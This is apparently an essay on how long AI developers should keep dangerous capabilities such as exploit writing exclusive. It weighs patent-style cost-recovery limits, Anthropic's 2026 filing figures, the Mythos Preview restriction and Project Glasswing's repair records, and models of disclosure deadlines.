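Staff costs appear twice because some staff build models and others keep the products running. Sevilla and colleagues assigned 60% of pay to research and 40% to operations, matching OpenAI's division of computing, but they say the true split is uncertain. Much of the pay is in shares, which takes no cash from the company but dilutes its existing owners. Leaving out research staff is hard to defend, since OpenAI could not have built GPT-5 without them. Once operating staff, marketing and offices are included, OpenAI roughly broke even before R&D, so it had almost nothing left to pay for development.

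Leaving out the cost of free users improves OpenAI's figures the most. Free users accounted for 40% to 50% of the computing it used to serve customers, and the table assumes half. The stricter definition of gross profit subtracts this cost because it comes directly from running the model, though a company could reasonably call it marketing, since some free users later pay. The choice matters far less at Anthropic, where projections reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* put the 2025 gross margin at 50% without the cost of free users and 47% with it.

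Under its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft reportedly receives about 20% of OpenAI's revenue. Sevilla and colleagues left this out because it divides profits between two companies and isn't a cost of running a model. That makes sense for judging whether AI models in general can pay for themselves. But OpenAI can't spend the money it gives Microsoft, so a forecast of when OpenAI will recover its development costs should deduct Microsoft's share.

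Development costs should include failed experiments, at least when they were part of the same effort. Nobody knows in advance which experiments will work, and a developer that counted only the successful ones would understate the cost of every model. But a developer could also count every abandoned project toward the cost of a model it wants to keep exclusive for longer.

Shared research creates a similar problem. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3, probably helped it build GPT-5, and some of the work on GPT-5 will help with later models. No way of dividing these costs is clearly correct, but a developer can at least charge each dollar only once. If OpenAI charged all of its 2025 research to GPT-5, it would have to treat the work done that year on GPT-5.2 as free. Charging each model for the research done since the previous major release, as Sevilla and colleagues roughly did, avoids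 most double counting and is easy for an outsider to check.

### What Anthropic's accounts add

Better figures have been available since late 2026, when Anthropic became the first standalone developer of leading AI models to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26. The SEC declared the registration effective on November 18, the day Anthropic priced its shares (Anthropic, 2026). The filing's cover states that the SEC has not vouched for the accuracy of its contents.

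US rules require independent auditors to check the annual accounts in such a filing, but figures for part of a year are usually unaudited. The revenue and operating loss figures for 2023 to 2025 are therefore more reliable than those for the first half of 2026.

Tom's Hardware reported the main half-year figures from the filing. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion serving paying customers, leaving a gross profit of $13.9 billion, or about $2.3 billion a month. Its gross margin was 85%, up from 12% a year earlier. The outlet estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use. Anthropic earned that much gross profit in under three months.

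That estimate leaves out salaries, and much of the research was for models Anthropic had not yet sold. A tougher test is how long the company would need to recover everything it spent in the previous year. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* gives 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, which imply operating costs of $12.6 billion. Excluding a $1.5 billion legal settlement, the total is $11.1 billion. At its early 2026 rate of gross profit, Anthropic would recover that amount, which includes the money it spent serving customers in 2025, in about five months.

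Anthropic's margin looks better than OpenAI's partly because of how it records sales. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic books the cloud company's cut under sales and marketing, so the cut doesn't reduce its 85% margin. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warned in June that this practice makes Anthropic's revenue look larger than that of companies that report only their own share. After partner fees and marketing, Anthropic kept 66%. At that rate, recovering the $11.1 billion would take about six months.

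Even so, these figures support Amodei's argument much better than GPT-5's do. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit, nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter. It still had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year because of a weak first quarter.

The five-month payback period can't be generalized to a typical model, because Anthropic's revenue was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and when sales grow that quickly almost any past investment looks small. Growth has since slowed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* gives quarterly revenue of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion for the first three quarters of 2026. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes the slowdown partly to stronger competition from OpenAI and partly to users disliking some of Anthropic's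 models.

Sales could also fall quickly. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* (Muppidi and Hirsch) notes that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the nine months to September, and that many customers can leave at any time. If Anthropic lost those five and its margin stayed the same, recovering development costs would take about a third longer.

Costs are rising too. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once all the capacity is available, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic will use some of that computing to serve customers and some to train new models, but it treats its computing as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split. Anthropic could take much longer to recover the cost of its next model than the early 2026 figures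 suggest.

OpenAI has not made a comparable public filing, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that it may not list its shares until at least next year. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the *Financial Times* verified. The revenue matches the $13.1 billion that Sevilla and colleagues used. The $34 billion covers all of the company's spending, including research and running costs, and doesn't show how much went to any one model, so it can't confirm their $5 billion figure for GPT-5.

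### The cost of one capability

A developer may want to hold back only one of its model's capabilities, such as writing exploits. It then needs to calculate how long it will take to recover the development costs of that capability, and the choice of method can change the answer from months to years.

Suppose a general model cost $5 billion and earns $500 million a month. Customers who want its hacking skill account for 5% of that profit, or $25 million a month, and the developer spent an extra $100 million training the skill. These figures are invented, but they show how far apart the methods are:

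- If the skill has to repay only the extra $100 million, recovery takes 4 months.
- If it has to repay 5% of the whole development cost, in line with its share of the profit, recovery takes 10 months.
- If it has to repay the entire $5 billion, recovery takes 200 months, or nearly 17 years.

The developer learns nothing new from the ten-month answer. Dividing the cost in the same proportion as the profit gives every capability the same recovery time as the whole model, because the proportion cancels out (sC / sg = C / g). The 200-month answer charges the whole model's cost against the profit from one capability, although other customers are already paying for the rest of what the model does.

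Counting only the extra cost makes the most sense for deciding about one capability, because the developer would have spent the rest anyway. But the extra cost can be hard to estimate. If a model becomes good at hacking because its developer made it better at programming in general, the extra cost may be close to zero, and so may the recovery time. Comparing two versions of a model can sometimes give an upper limit. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the improvement in exploit writing cost at most what Z.ai spent between the two.

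The profit from one skill is just as hard to isolate. Many of Anthropic's customers pay for the amount of text the model reads and writes, and others pay a monthly subscription, so a bill doesn't show which skill the customer wanted. A developer that sells versions with and without a skill could compare how much customers pay for each. Otherwise it has to estimate the skill's share of the profit from usage records, and it has an interest in the result.

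Anthropic's accounts suggest that a developer may not need to sell a dangerous capability widely to recover its costs. During the first half of 2026, only selected partners could use Mythos Preview, and the public could use Fable 5 for three days in June, with filters that blocked advanced hacking requests. Whatever the partners paid, most of the $16.29 billion probably came from Anthropic's other models.

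## Deciding whether cost recovery should set the limit

One way to set an end date is to let a developer keep a capability exclusive only until it has recovered its costs. Because a model is expensive to train but cheap to copy, a developer may need a period as the only seller to make the investment worthwhile. Once customers have repaid the cost, that reason for exclusivity no longer applies. Further months would bring the developer more profit and more power over customers and rivals, while everyone else pays a higher price or goes without.

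Nobody seems to have published this proposal for AI in quite this form. It comes from the economics of patents, which let inventors stop others from using an invention for a set time. Arditti (1966), in *A Word on Optimal Patent Life*, argued against giving every patent the same length. He wanted each to last long enough to earn the return that would persuade the inventor to start the project, "and no more". *Economics of Patent Law Revisited* (2007) also examined a patent term based on return on investment.

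The most detailed version comes from Marcowitz-Bitton, Kaplan and Perel (2020), in *Recoupment Patent*. A US patent normally lasts 20 years from the application, whatever the invention cost. Under their proposal, protection would end once an inventor had earned back their documented spending, including spending on failed attempts, plus a fixed percentage of profit. The patent office would estimate the end date in advance so that other companies could plan, and inventors would report their progress at each renewal. *Recalibrating Patent Protection for Covid-19 Vaccines* applies the same idea to vaccines and allows "a handsome profit".

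The argument for letting cost recovery set the limit is strongest when a capability cost almost nothing extra to develop. This may be true of a hacking skill that came from general improvements in programming. Marcowitz-Bitton and colleagues reason that an invention that required no investment needs no incentive, however valuable it turns out to be.

But exclusivity ends differently for patents and AI models. An inventor publishes the invention to get a patent, so anyone can use it once the patent expires. An AI developer's exclusivity rests mainly on secrecy and control of its servers, and lasts until the developer opens access or somebody else catches up. Marcowitz-Bitton and colleagues accept that inventors who can safely rely on secrecy won't apply for a patent. A cost-recovery limit for AI would therefore need a binding promise or a regulation to make the developer open access.

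### Nordhaus's trade-off between incentive and access

In the 1960s, the economist William Nordhaus worked out the standard theory of how long patents should last. *The Optimal Life of a Patent* starts from the observation that information is expensive to produce but cheap to reproduce. If anyone can copy it at once, companies may not produce it, or may keep it to themselves. But if one company controls it, the price rises above the running cost, and some people who would have paid that cost go without.

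Suppose a government lengthens the exclusive period for every new AI capability by one month. Because of the extra profit, developers build two capabilities that they would otherwise have skipped, each worth $300 million to society, for a gain of $600 million. But some people must wait another month for 100 capabilities that developers would have built anyway, at a loss of $5 million each, or $500 million in total. The gain exceeds the loss, so the extra month is worthwhile. If a second extra month would bring only one more new capability, the gain would be $300 million against a loss of about $510 million, so the government should add only the first month.

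A single term for everyone is a compromise, because it gives some developers more time than they need and others too little. The cost-recovery proposal tries to avoid this by giving each developer just enough time to make its own project worthwhile. That is a little longer than the time needed to break even, because investors who put in $5 billion and get back only $5 billion have lost what the money could have earned elsewhere. Adding a 20% return extends the ten-month estimate for GPT-5 to twelve months.

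Two refinements to the theory have opposite implications. *IP and Market Size* (2016) concludes that protection should shrink as the market grows. This fits the proposal well, because a developer with more customers can recover the same cost sooner, and the AI market has grown extremely quickly.

*A Minimum Optimal Patent Term*, however, criticises Nordhaus for assuming that investment and innovation happen at fixed times. If developers can choose when to start, a longer exclusive period may end sooner. Suppose a project with six months of exclusivity becomes worthwhile only after computing gets cheaper, so the capability appears in January 2029 and opens to everyone that July. With twelve months, the developer starts earlier, finishes in January 2028 and opens access in January 2029. The public gets access six months sooner under the longer term. Past a certain length, extending the term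 only delays access. The theory also assumes that getting a capability a year earlier is a benefit, which is far from obvious when the capability is dangerous.

### What Bostrom adds

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this kind of reasoning to AI, focusing on developers that publish their code and research. Openness lets more people use what already exists at little more than its running cost, but it may weaken the incentive to create something new. Bostrom thinks society could still gain if progress slowed slightly, but would probably lose much more than it gained if progress slowed a lot.

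Bostrom distinguishes a rule that pushes every developer towards openness from one developer's decision to be more open. A general rule lowers the profit everyone can expect from future projects, and he finds its effect on progress ambiguous. A voluntary decision leaves other developers' incentives mostly intact and probably speeds progress, although he cites a model in which free releases crowd out so much commercial research that growth falls. So even if one rich company could afford to give up exclusivity once it had recovered its costs, a law that made every company do so might still discourage investment.

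He also gives a reason for exclusivity unrelated to profit. A developer might need six more months to build and test the controls on a very advanced system. It can pause if it has a long lead, but in a close race, pausing lets a less careful developer get ahead. A lead also lets a developer use safeguards that make its system slower or less capable. Publishing a model or its training method reduces this freedom if it helps rivals catch up, whether or not the developer has recovered its costs.

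This weakens the claim that exclusivity after break-even brings only profit and power. But Bostrom was thinking about superintelligent systems, and a developer that keeps a hacking model exclusive may use the lead to build the next model faster. The extra time helps safety only if the developer spends it on safety work.

Bostrom also points out that a policy of openness isn't a credible commitment to share if the developer can reverse it. A promise to open access at break-even is weak for the same reason, and also because the developer calculates the break-even date.

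### Commercial exclusivity and safety restrictions

The most serious problem with the proposal is that a capability's cost has nothing to do with its danger. Suppose two developers build equally good exploit-writing models that each earn $100 million a month. One cost $100 million to build and the other $2 billion. Under the proposal, the first developer has to open access after one month and the second after twenty, though an attacker could do the same damage with either model.

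A supporter of the limit can reply that it covers only commercial exclusivity, and that a developer may still restrict access for safety reasons. This reply works, but it makes the proposal much narrower. A developer that has recovered its costs may lose its claim to be the only seller, but it doesn't follow that it should give the capability to everyone who asks.

| | Commercial exclusivity | Safety restriction |
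|---|---|---|
| Whom it keeps out | Rivals, and customers who won't pay the price | Likely attackers, and people the developer can't vet |
| What justifies it | Costs still to recover, with a return for risk | The harm that wider access would add, set against the help it would give defenders |
| What should end it | Cost recovery | Working defences, or substitutes that make the restriction pointless |
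| What an outsider should check | Accounts | Capability tests and records of repairs |

A developer can end commercial exclusivity and keep its safety restrictions. Once it has recovered its costs, it could license the model to competing hosting companies that apply the same vetting and safeguards, and give access to security firms that sell rival products. It could do both without publishing the weights. Conversely, a developer with a harmless capability and large unrecovered costs has a commercial reason for exclusivity but no safety reason.

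The same measure often serves both safety and commercial purposes. A developer that opens a model only to selected partners keeps out both attackers and rivals, so it can cite safety to justify a decision it made for commercial reasons. One test is whether the restriction would still make sense if the developer earned nothing from it. Refusing an anonymous account would pass this test, but refusing a well-vetted security company because it competes with the developer would not.

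### When rivals arrive first

A cost-recovery limit changes nothing if rivals catch up before a developer breaks even, as they did with GPT-5. It could even make matters worse, because competition can postpone break-even indefinitely. If the developer's restrictions end only at break-even, a commercial failure can keep them in place permanently, even though they no longer protect its sales. The proposal therefore also needs a fixed date by which the restrictions must end.

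A cost-recovery limit that has no effect in competitive markets can still affect developers in less competitive ones. For example, Anthropic's payback period of about five months is shorter than some estimates of how long open models take to catch up at hacking. A single skill that costs little extra to develop could pay for itself sooner. The limit is therefore most likely to affect very profitable developers with long leads, who have the weakest commercial case for more time.

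### Paying for the projects that failed

Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a one-in-three chance of success. A developer that runs three such projects spends $300 million and can expect one of them to succeed, so the success has to earn three times its own cost. More generally, a project that costs C and succeeds with probability p has to earn at least

C / p

when it succeeds. If the limit stopped the developer at C, it would get back an average of $33 million for every $100 million it spent, and it would do better not to start. At a profit of $25 million a month, counting the risk lengthens the exclusive period from 4 months to 12.

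Marcowitz-Bitton and colleagues deal with this by counting failures as part of the investment, and on that basis they cite costs of up to $2.4 billion for a new drug. But a company's accounts record only its own failures. If three start-ups each spend $100 million and one succeeds, the survivor can show costs of $100 million, while a large company that ran the same three projects can show $300 million. Both took the same risk with each project, but the large company would get three times as long.

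A fairer limit would use the odds of success at the start of the project. But Kremer (1998) notes that a government may not know the costs and expected benefits of research beforehand, and afterwards every developer has a reason to say that success was unlikely. A regulator could apply an average success rate to the whole industry, which no single company could easily manipulate, but that would underpay the riskiest projects and overpay the safest. Companies would then be likely to invest less in innovative research. Shtilerman argues in *Pharmaceutical Inventions* that equal rewards for unequal risks already draw drug companies' money away from such research.

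### The incentive to overstate costs

If higher costs entitle developers to a longer exclusive period, they will want to report higher costs. Derek Lowe, a drug company researcher, raised this objection to a similar proposal in an exchange quoted by Econlib (2004), predicting "a powerful incentive to hocus one's R&D figures". An extra year on a drug patent can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

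Developers might also spend more than they need to. If the permitted profit is 20%, a developer that spends another $100 million may earn another $120 million before the limit applies, so even a wasteful training run can be profitable. Without a permitted profit, a developer gains nothing from waste, but it can still gain by mislabelling costs. If OpenAI had counted $1 billion of research for its next model as a cost of GPT-5, it would have extended GPT-5's limit by two months without spending more.

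Marcowitz-Bitton and colleagues propose fees that rise with the investment an inventor declares. The inventor would have to prove the amount in any licensing negotiation or lawsuit, and divide the cost of shared research equally among the patents that came out of it. Tax returns and stock market filings would help check the figures. These safeguards would make it risky for a listed company to make up spending, but they wouldn't settle how to divide real spending among models and skills. Company-wide accounts such as Anthropic's don't show the split, and equal division means little for a model with hundreds of skills that nobody has listed.

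They are also not very worried that inventors would slow their sales to stay under the limit. They argue that inventors want their money quickly and usually can't control how fast a product sells, though they acknowledge some exceptions among drug companies. But an AI developer that opens a model only to selected partners does control its sales. Every month it restricts the model for safety delays cost recovery, and so gives it more commercial exclusivity later. A developer can also use a restricted model to write its own software, which repays some of the cost without producing revenue.

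A regulator could reduce this problem by crediting internal use at market prices. It could also set the limit in advance from forecast sales and refuse to extend it if the developer sells less than expected. The second method is harder to manipulate, but it makes the limit a fixed term based on a forecast.

### Recovering costs without exclusivity

The proposal assumes that developers recover their costs through exclusive sales, but they have other sources of income. Bostrom points out that copying takes time even when it is legal, and that a company can profit from something its invention makes more valuable, such as technical support. *First mover advantages and optimal patent protection* (Scherer, 2015) lists a head start, lower costs from experience and a better reputation as ways to recover research spending without a patent. A developer can also publish a model's weights and keep selling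 hosted access to customers who lack the chips or staff to run it.

This means that exclusivity can end well before break-even. Suppose a model cost $600 million and earns $100 million a month while it is exclusive. Recovery through exclusive sales takes six months. But if the developer could still earn $20 million a month for ten months after exclusivity ended, it would need only four exclusive months:

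4 × $100 million + 10 × $20 million = $600 million

The developer would break even in month 14, ten months after opening access. By the proposal's own logic, exclusivity should therefore end once future income is likely to cover the remaining cost. Waiting until the break-even date gives the developer more protection than it needs.

Competing hosts can push a developer's later income towards zero. ICLE's *A Framework for Understanding and Evaluating AI Commercialization Strategies* warns that companies may struggle to make money from open-source AI, which may discourage investment. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* predicts that, other things being equal, a closed model will earn more from hosted access in the short run. A developer that relies on later sales therefore takes a risk that it would have avoided with exclusive sales.

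A government could take over that risk by offering a prize for a capability that meets a stated test, or by buying out the developer's exclusive rights once the capability exists. An auction is one way to price a buyout. Companies bid for the rights, and the government uses the bids to estimate what the rights are worth, pays the developer about that much, and opens the rights to everyone. Occasionally it sells them to the highest bidder instead, which gives companies a reason to bid seriously.

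For a dangerous capability, buying access for defenders makes more sense than opening the rights to everyone or selling them to the highest bidder. If developing a hacking skill cost $100 million and had a one-in-three chance of success, a $300 million public contract would cover the cost and the risk, and the developer would have no financial need to sell the skill to anyone else. The government could then keep the safety restriction for as long as the evidence supported it.

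*Patent Prizes* discusses the costs of raising public money, running the system and settling disputes. A government negotiating with the only developer of a capability may well also pay too much. But public purchase is the only one of these methods that pays the developer without relying on high prices or wide sales.

### Why developers may withhold too long or release too soon

Commey describes a private developer as choosing the release policy that gives the highest value of

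U = π − χJ

where π is its profit, J is the harm that follows and χ is the share of that harm the developer bears itself, for example through lawsuits. The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars, for a developer that bears 10% of the harm. The last column subtracts all of the harm from the profit. Benefits to users are left out to keep the sums simple.

| Situation | Choice | Profit | Harm | Result for developer | Result for society |
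|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders need the tool | Withhold | 300 | 400 | 260 | −100 |
| | Release | 100 | 150 | 85 | −50 |
| Release would undercut a rival | Withhold | 200 | 100 | 190 | 100 |
| | Release | 300 | 900 | 210 | −600 |

In the first situation, the developer withholds a tool that society would be better off having. It would prefer to release the tool only if it bore more than 80% of the harm. In the second, the developer releases a model it should have withheld, and it would withhold the model if it bore more than 12.5% of the harm.

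Both situations have real counterparts. Chatham House reports that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral became less open, and that critics questioned whether safety was the main reason. Commey notes that a developer may instead release a model to make a competitor's product less valuable or to set a technical standard, while other people bear the losses from misuse. OODA Loop's *Open models for AI were inevitable* calls free models the fastest-growing challenge to the profit margins of Anthropic and OpenAI, and welcomes the competition. Customers gain from lower prices, but a developer that gives away a dangerous model to attract them still doesn't pay for the damage from attacks that use it.

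A cost-recovery limit restrains a developer that wants to withhold a dangerous capability for too long, but it has no effect on one that wants to release it too early.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, commentators offered three explanations: caution, publicity and a shortage of computing power. Waters considers all three in *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity* and concludes that an outsider can't tell how much of the decision was self-interest.

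Anthropic said it limited access to Mythos out of caution, so that partners could find and fix flaws in common software first. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Waters that Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its coding product and couldn't have served everyone who wanted Mythos. Critics suspected that Anthropic wanted publicity, because frightening claims attract interest and make a company seem to have something its rivals lack. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares at the time. Anthropic had not published its full test results, so researchers could not easily check its warning.

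The restriction alone doesn't show which of these motives Anthropic had, because a company with any of them might have made the same choice. Anthropic also gave its partners $100 million in credits to use the model, which Waters says might answer charges of profiteering, though free credits are also good marketing. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million. If Mythos had the 85% gross margin that the company reported for the first half of the year, serving them would have cost about $15 million. But if computing was as scarce as Schneier believed, Anthropic could have sold the same capacity to other customers, and the credits cost it up to the full $100 million.

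Later events are more informative. The AI Security Institute's tests confirmed that Mythos Preview was more capable than earlier models, so the warning was not just publicity. In June, Anthropic put filters on the public Fable 5 to block hacking requests. A company that was only short of computing power would limit usage or raise the price, with no reason to single out hacking. The filters are good evidence that Anthropic was worried about misuse in June, or at least about being blamed for it. They are weaker evidence about April, when it may have had less computing power available.

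Even if we knew why Anthropic restricted Mythos, we would not know whether the restriction was right. A company that restricts a model because it is short of computing power may still do good by serving defenders first, and a sincerely cautious one may choose the wrong defenders or wait too long to release the model. Waters notes that software companies without access couldn't assure customers that Mythos had checked their products, which gave an advantage to rivals that could. A list of the companies that applied for access, with Anthropic's reasons for any refusals, would show whether Anthropic chose partners for the software they protect or for their value as customers.

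## Setting the time that defenders need

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview gave selected defenders a head start, and public records now cover seven months of how they used it. The records are patchy, but they are the best evidence so far on how long such a head start needs to be. They suggest that the time people need to fix flaws should determine its length, because a model can find flaws far faster than anyone can fix them.

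### What Anthropic promised in April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, along with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to organisations responsible for important software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks among the partners. *Claude Mythos #2*, by thezvi, adds more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

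Besides the $100 million in free credits, Anthropic committed $4 million in cash donations. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic had no plans to release the model widely. It expected the work to take many months and promised to report on progress after 90 days.

Anthropic published an update after only 45 days, on May 22. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

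The 90 days ended on July 6. *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), published on flyingpenguin, a blog critical of the project, advised companies to delay any decision that relied on Anthropic's claims until then. Anthropic does not appear to have published a separate report in July, so the closest thing to the report it promised is the May update, which covers only half the period.

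### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Anthropic itself also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic and six outside security firms had checked 1,752 of those 6,202, confirming 90.6% as real flaws and 62.4% as both real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who are often volunteers, and they had fixed 75.

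The table covers flaws of every severity. The counts of reports for September and November exclude any that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates.

| Date | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Repaired | Share of reports repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| September 8 | 26,153 | 2,298 | 202 | 9% |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

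The early June counts of reports and repairs come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The later rows use Anthropic's public ledger, which Garrity analysed for the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The ledger gained almost 12,000 findings but only 15 repairs between September and November, according to his follow-up for VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

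The ledger almost certainly misses many repairs. In September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when the ledger listed 202, and VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. The ledger also leaves out much of what partners fixed in their own products. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations published 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Companies usually publish a flaw once they have a patch, so the partners were probably fixing many. But even if open-source repairs were really three times the ledger's figure, maintainers would have fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

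Some reports didn't need a fix. Where the ledger gives severity ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to assess nine.

False alarms still take up defenders' time, because somebody has to check them. On October 8 Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic then launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. The tool removes a bottleneck at Anthropic but gives more work to maintainers, some of whom had already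 asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

Organisations that control their own code can patch it much faster than open-source projects can. Business customers using Anthropic's security product with the publicly available Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. An AI developer therefore can't assume that everyone will repair flaws as quickly as its best-staffed partners.

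### Schneier's assessment

Bruce Schneier became more critical of the project as results came in. In April, Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge. What Comes Next May Push Us Beyond* described the restriction as the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers had long wanted, but objected that Anthropic had shown its successes without saying how often the model raised false alarms, so outsiders couldn't judge the decision. The essay also argued that 50 companies can't replace the expertise of the whole research community, particularly for medical devices, industrial controls and other specialised software.

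Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* in June that "almost none" of the flaws had been patched and that something about the data looked wrong to him. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In his April essay, he had noted that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models.

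thezvi had already answered that argument. Finding a flaw again is easier when you know it exists and roughly where to look, so the fair test is whether other models can find new flaws of similar quality at a similar speed and cost. Mozilla's results and the AI Security Institute's tests also make it hard to believe that Mythos was no better than earlier models. Schneier's complaint about repairs has held up better. Anthropic replied in advance that maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day repair period, but by November that period had passed for all the flaws it reported in the spring.

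VulnCheck also objects that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws, which suggests to Garrity that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if the head start had worked, because maintainers would have patched the flaws before attackers learned of them. And the count leaves out the flaws that Anthropic hasn't yet published.

### When the public got access

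In May, Anthropic said it was holding back models of this class because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It released Fable 5 to the public 18 days later, on June 9, with filters for hacking requests. Apart from the suspension in June, the public has had access to a model of this class ever since, but without most of its hacking skill.

June 9 was 63 days after the April announcement. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. An unfiltered release in June would have given attackers the model before the 90-day deadline had passed, even for flaws found on the day of the announcement. The filters let Anthropic sell the model while selected defenders kept their head start in hacking.

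Some evidence suggests that the filters worked. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable misuse cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. However, Anthropic chose the cases and could include only misuse it had detected.

A rival's release ended the head start. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits 129 days after the April announcement, and anyone could download it once Z.ai published the weights. In early September, Anthropic's ledger listed 202 repairs. Anthropic has given more defenders access over time, including 150 additional organisations. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that by October 7 Anthropic had merged Glasswing with its programme for approved security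 professionals to form three levels of access.

### The best deadline for a single flaw

Security researchers faced a smaller version of this decision long before AI. Someone who finds a flaw must decide how long to keep it secret while the software's owner writes a patch. The economists Arora, Telang and Xu modelled this choice. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports their result that the best policy is a deadline long enough for the owner to patch the flaw but short enough to make the owner hurry.

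Suppose a company could patch a flaw in 60 days if it hurried, but would take 150 days without pressure. With a 30-day deadline for public disclosure, attackers learn of the flaw a month before the company can patch it. With a 180-day deadline, the company takes its 150 days, and attackers have longer to find the flaw on their own. A deadline slightly over 60 days avoids both problems. The software industry settled on 90 days, sometimes with another 30.

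A developer that gives partners an open-ended window loses the pressure a deadline creates, so it has a reason to announce an end date even if that date might later have to change. But a deadline only speeds up people who have the staff to work faster, so an unpaid maintainer with 40 unread reports needs help more than a deadline.

Landolt and colleagues list three conditions for this kind of secrecy to work: attackers don't already know the flaw, the owner can patch it before attackers rediscover it, and users can install the patch before attackers use it to work out an exploit. AI makes all three less likely to hold. A patch shows what changed, which often points straight to the flaw. Attackers used to need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit, and Landolt and colleagues cite evidence that they now need hours. Defenders can therefore be in the most danger between the release of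 a patch and its installation.

They then apply the same reasoning to the release of a whole model. In their simulation, a defender has to find a flaw, build a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or derive one from a patch. Giving the defender a better model first helps, but giving it to both sides at the same time doesn't help the defender and can make things worse, because the attacker still has fewer steps to complete.

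That result depends on the attacker remaining one model generation behind until the public release. The simulation also uses abilities estimated by a panel of language models, so the result supports having a window but provides little evidence about how many months it should last.

### Commey's model of the race

Commey drops the assumption that attackers stay behind. In his model, restricting a capability helps defenders relative to attackers only if it delays attackers more. With his illustrative rates, restriction delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but it can still be worthwhile if it keeps out enough opportunistic attackers. CEPA, a policy institute, argues that restrictions at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders behind.

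A defender-first window changes the race because selected defenders get the model on the first day. They then have to put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let *m* be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, *s* the rate at which attackers find substitutes and *t* the length of the window. If both rates are constant, the chance density that defenders finish at time *u* is me^(−mu), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute then is e^(−su). Multiplying the two and adding up over the window gives the chance of success:

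P = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

The fraction is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the window never closed. The rest of the formula is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Commey uses an average of 4.8 months for the time selected defenders need. AISI measured a 4-to-7-month lag for open models, and the middle of that range, 5.5 months, can serve as the average time attackers need. If these averages hold, the rates are 1/4.8 and 1/5.5 a month, and a three-month window succeeds about 37% of the time. Attackers find a substitute first in another 32% of cases, and the public release comes before either side has finished in the remaining 31%.

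| Average time for defenders | Average time for attackers | Three-month window | One-year window | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 5.5 months | 37% | 53% | 53% |
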